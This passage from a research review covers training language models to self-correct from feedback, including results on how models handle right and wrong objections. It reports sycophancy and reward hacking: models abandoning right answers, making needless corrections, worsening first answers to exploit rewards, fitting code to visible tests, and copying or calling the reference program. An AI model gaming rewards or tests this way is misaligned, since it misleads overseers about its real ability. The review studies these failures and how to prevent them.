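The student gets criticism only after a wrong answer, and the teacher always knows the solution. The model therefore never sees a bad objection to a right answer during training, and it might learn to change its answer whenever anyone objects. Klissarov and colleagues raise the possibility of sycophancy but leave it for future work. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) points out the opposite risk, that a model can earn rewards on later attempts while ignoring the feedback. A higher score doesn't prove that the model used the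 criticism, so replacing the feedback with an irrelevant message would test whether it did.

Another approach, self-distillation, uses feedback to improve first answers. One copy of the model receives the feedback and another doesn't, and training moves the second copy's word choices towards the first's. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses people's follow-up messages as the feedback. Unrelated follow-ups produce almost no training signal, which is useful because many messages aren't criticism. But a mistaken objection is related to the answer, so training on it could still make the model's answers worse.

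Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that a critique of each step in the model's own reasoning outperformed a reference solution by 5.27 points and ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 points. A reference solution usually takes a different route to the answer, so it pushes the model to change even its correct steps.

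### Accepting good objections and rejecting bad ones

Abbasloo and Cheng include bad objections in training. The model answers a question, then argues against its answer in a separate context, even if the answer is right. It then returns to its first role, judges whether the answer proposed in the objection is correct, and gives a final answer. The model earns points for a right first answer, a correct judgment and a right final answer. It loses points if it abandons a right answer or ends up wrong after a correct objection.

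They tested the trained models against objections from 17 models, including stronger ones. The table's first two columns give the share of cases where the model ended with the right answer.

| Model and training | First answer right, objection wrong | First answer wrong, objection right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3% | 84.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.1% | 86.1% | 63.1% |
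| Qwen3-8B, trained on objections | 88.9% | 53.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 25.1% | 93.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 28.9% | 90.2% | 54.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, trained on objections | 89.5% | 55.4% | 67.4% |

SCoRe's training doesn't include objections, and it hardly changed how the models responded to them. Training on objections made the models much better at keeping right answers, but they accepted correct objections much less often. Ma and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained models to resist pressure.

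Abbasloo and Cheng show that the models got better at telling good objections from bad ones, so the gain doesn't come only from rejecting more objections. But its size depends on how often objections are right. For Qwen, training added 35.6 points when the objection was wrong and took away 30.8 when it was right. At those rates, the trained model would do worse than the untrained one if correct objections outnumbered wrong ones by more than about 1.2 to 1. Users who bother to correct a model may well be right more often than that.

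The researchers had seen models worsen their first answers to exploit such rewards, so they checked first-answer accuracy on the nine benchmarks. It rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma. Under the final reward, a model can't earn more by deliberately getting its first answer wrong than by getting it right.

### Needless edits and visible tests

Rewarding corrections can also lead to unnecessary ones. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that some methods produced many corrections but had lower final accuracy, which suggests that models were correcting themselves without good reason. The damage rate measures how many right answers a model changes to wrong ones, and Kumar, Cho and their colleagues all report it. It doesn't count edits that keep an answer right but make it longer or harder to follow. For code,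 the excess measure by Zhu and colleagues could detect those edits.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a related failure. A model earned separate points for right answers and for certain behaviours. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and only a test on held-out questions revealed the problem. The guide recommends rewarding behaviour only when the answer is right. Applied to self-correction, this would stop a model from earning points for corrections that lead to a wrong answer, but it would still reward a pointless "Wait, let me check" before a right one.

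When tests provide the reward, a model may write code that fits only those tests. Kumar and colleagues' MBPP prompts list tests the program should pass, so a model could write special cases for them. The model doesn't see HumanEval's tests, so SCoRe's gain there suggests that the model had learned more than how to write special cases.

*Kevin* (2025) found direct evidence of cheating in training that rewards several rounds of code revision. Models had to write fast replacements for programs that run on graphics processors. A small model often copied the reference program or called it from inside its own code. A stronger model rewrote only simple operations and left the computationally heavy ones to the existing library. The researchers then gave no reward to any answer that used the library's functions for these operations.
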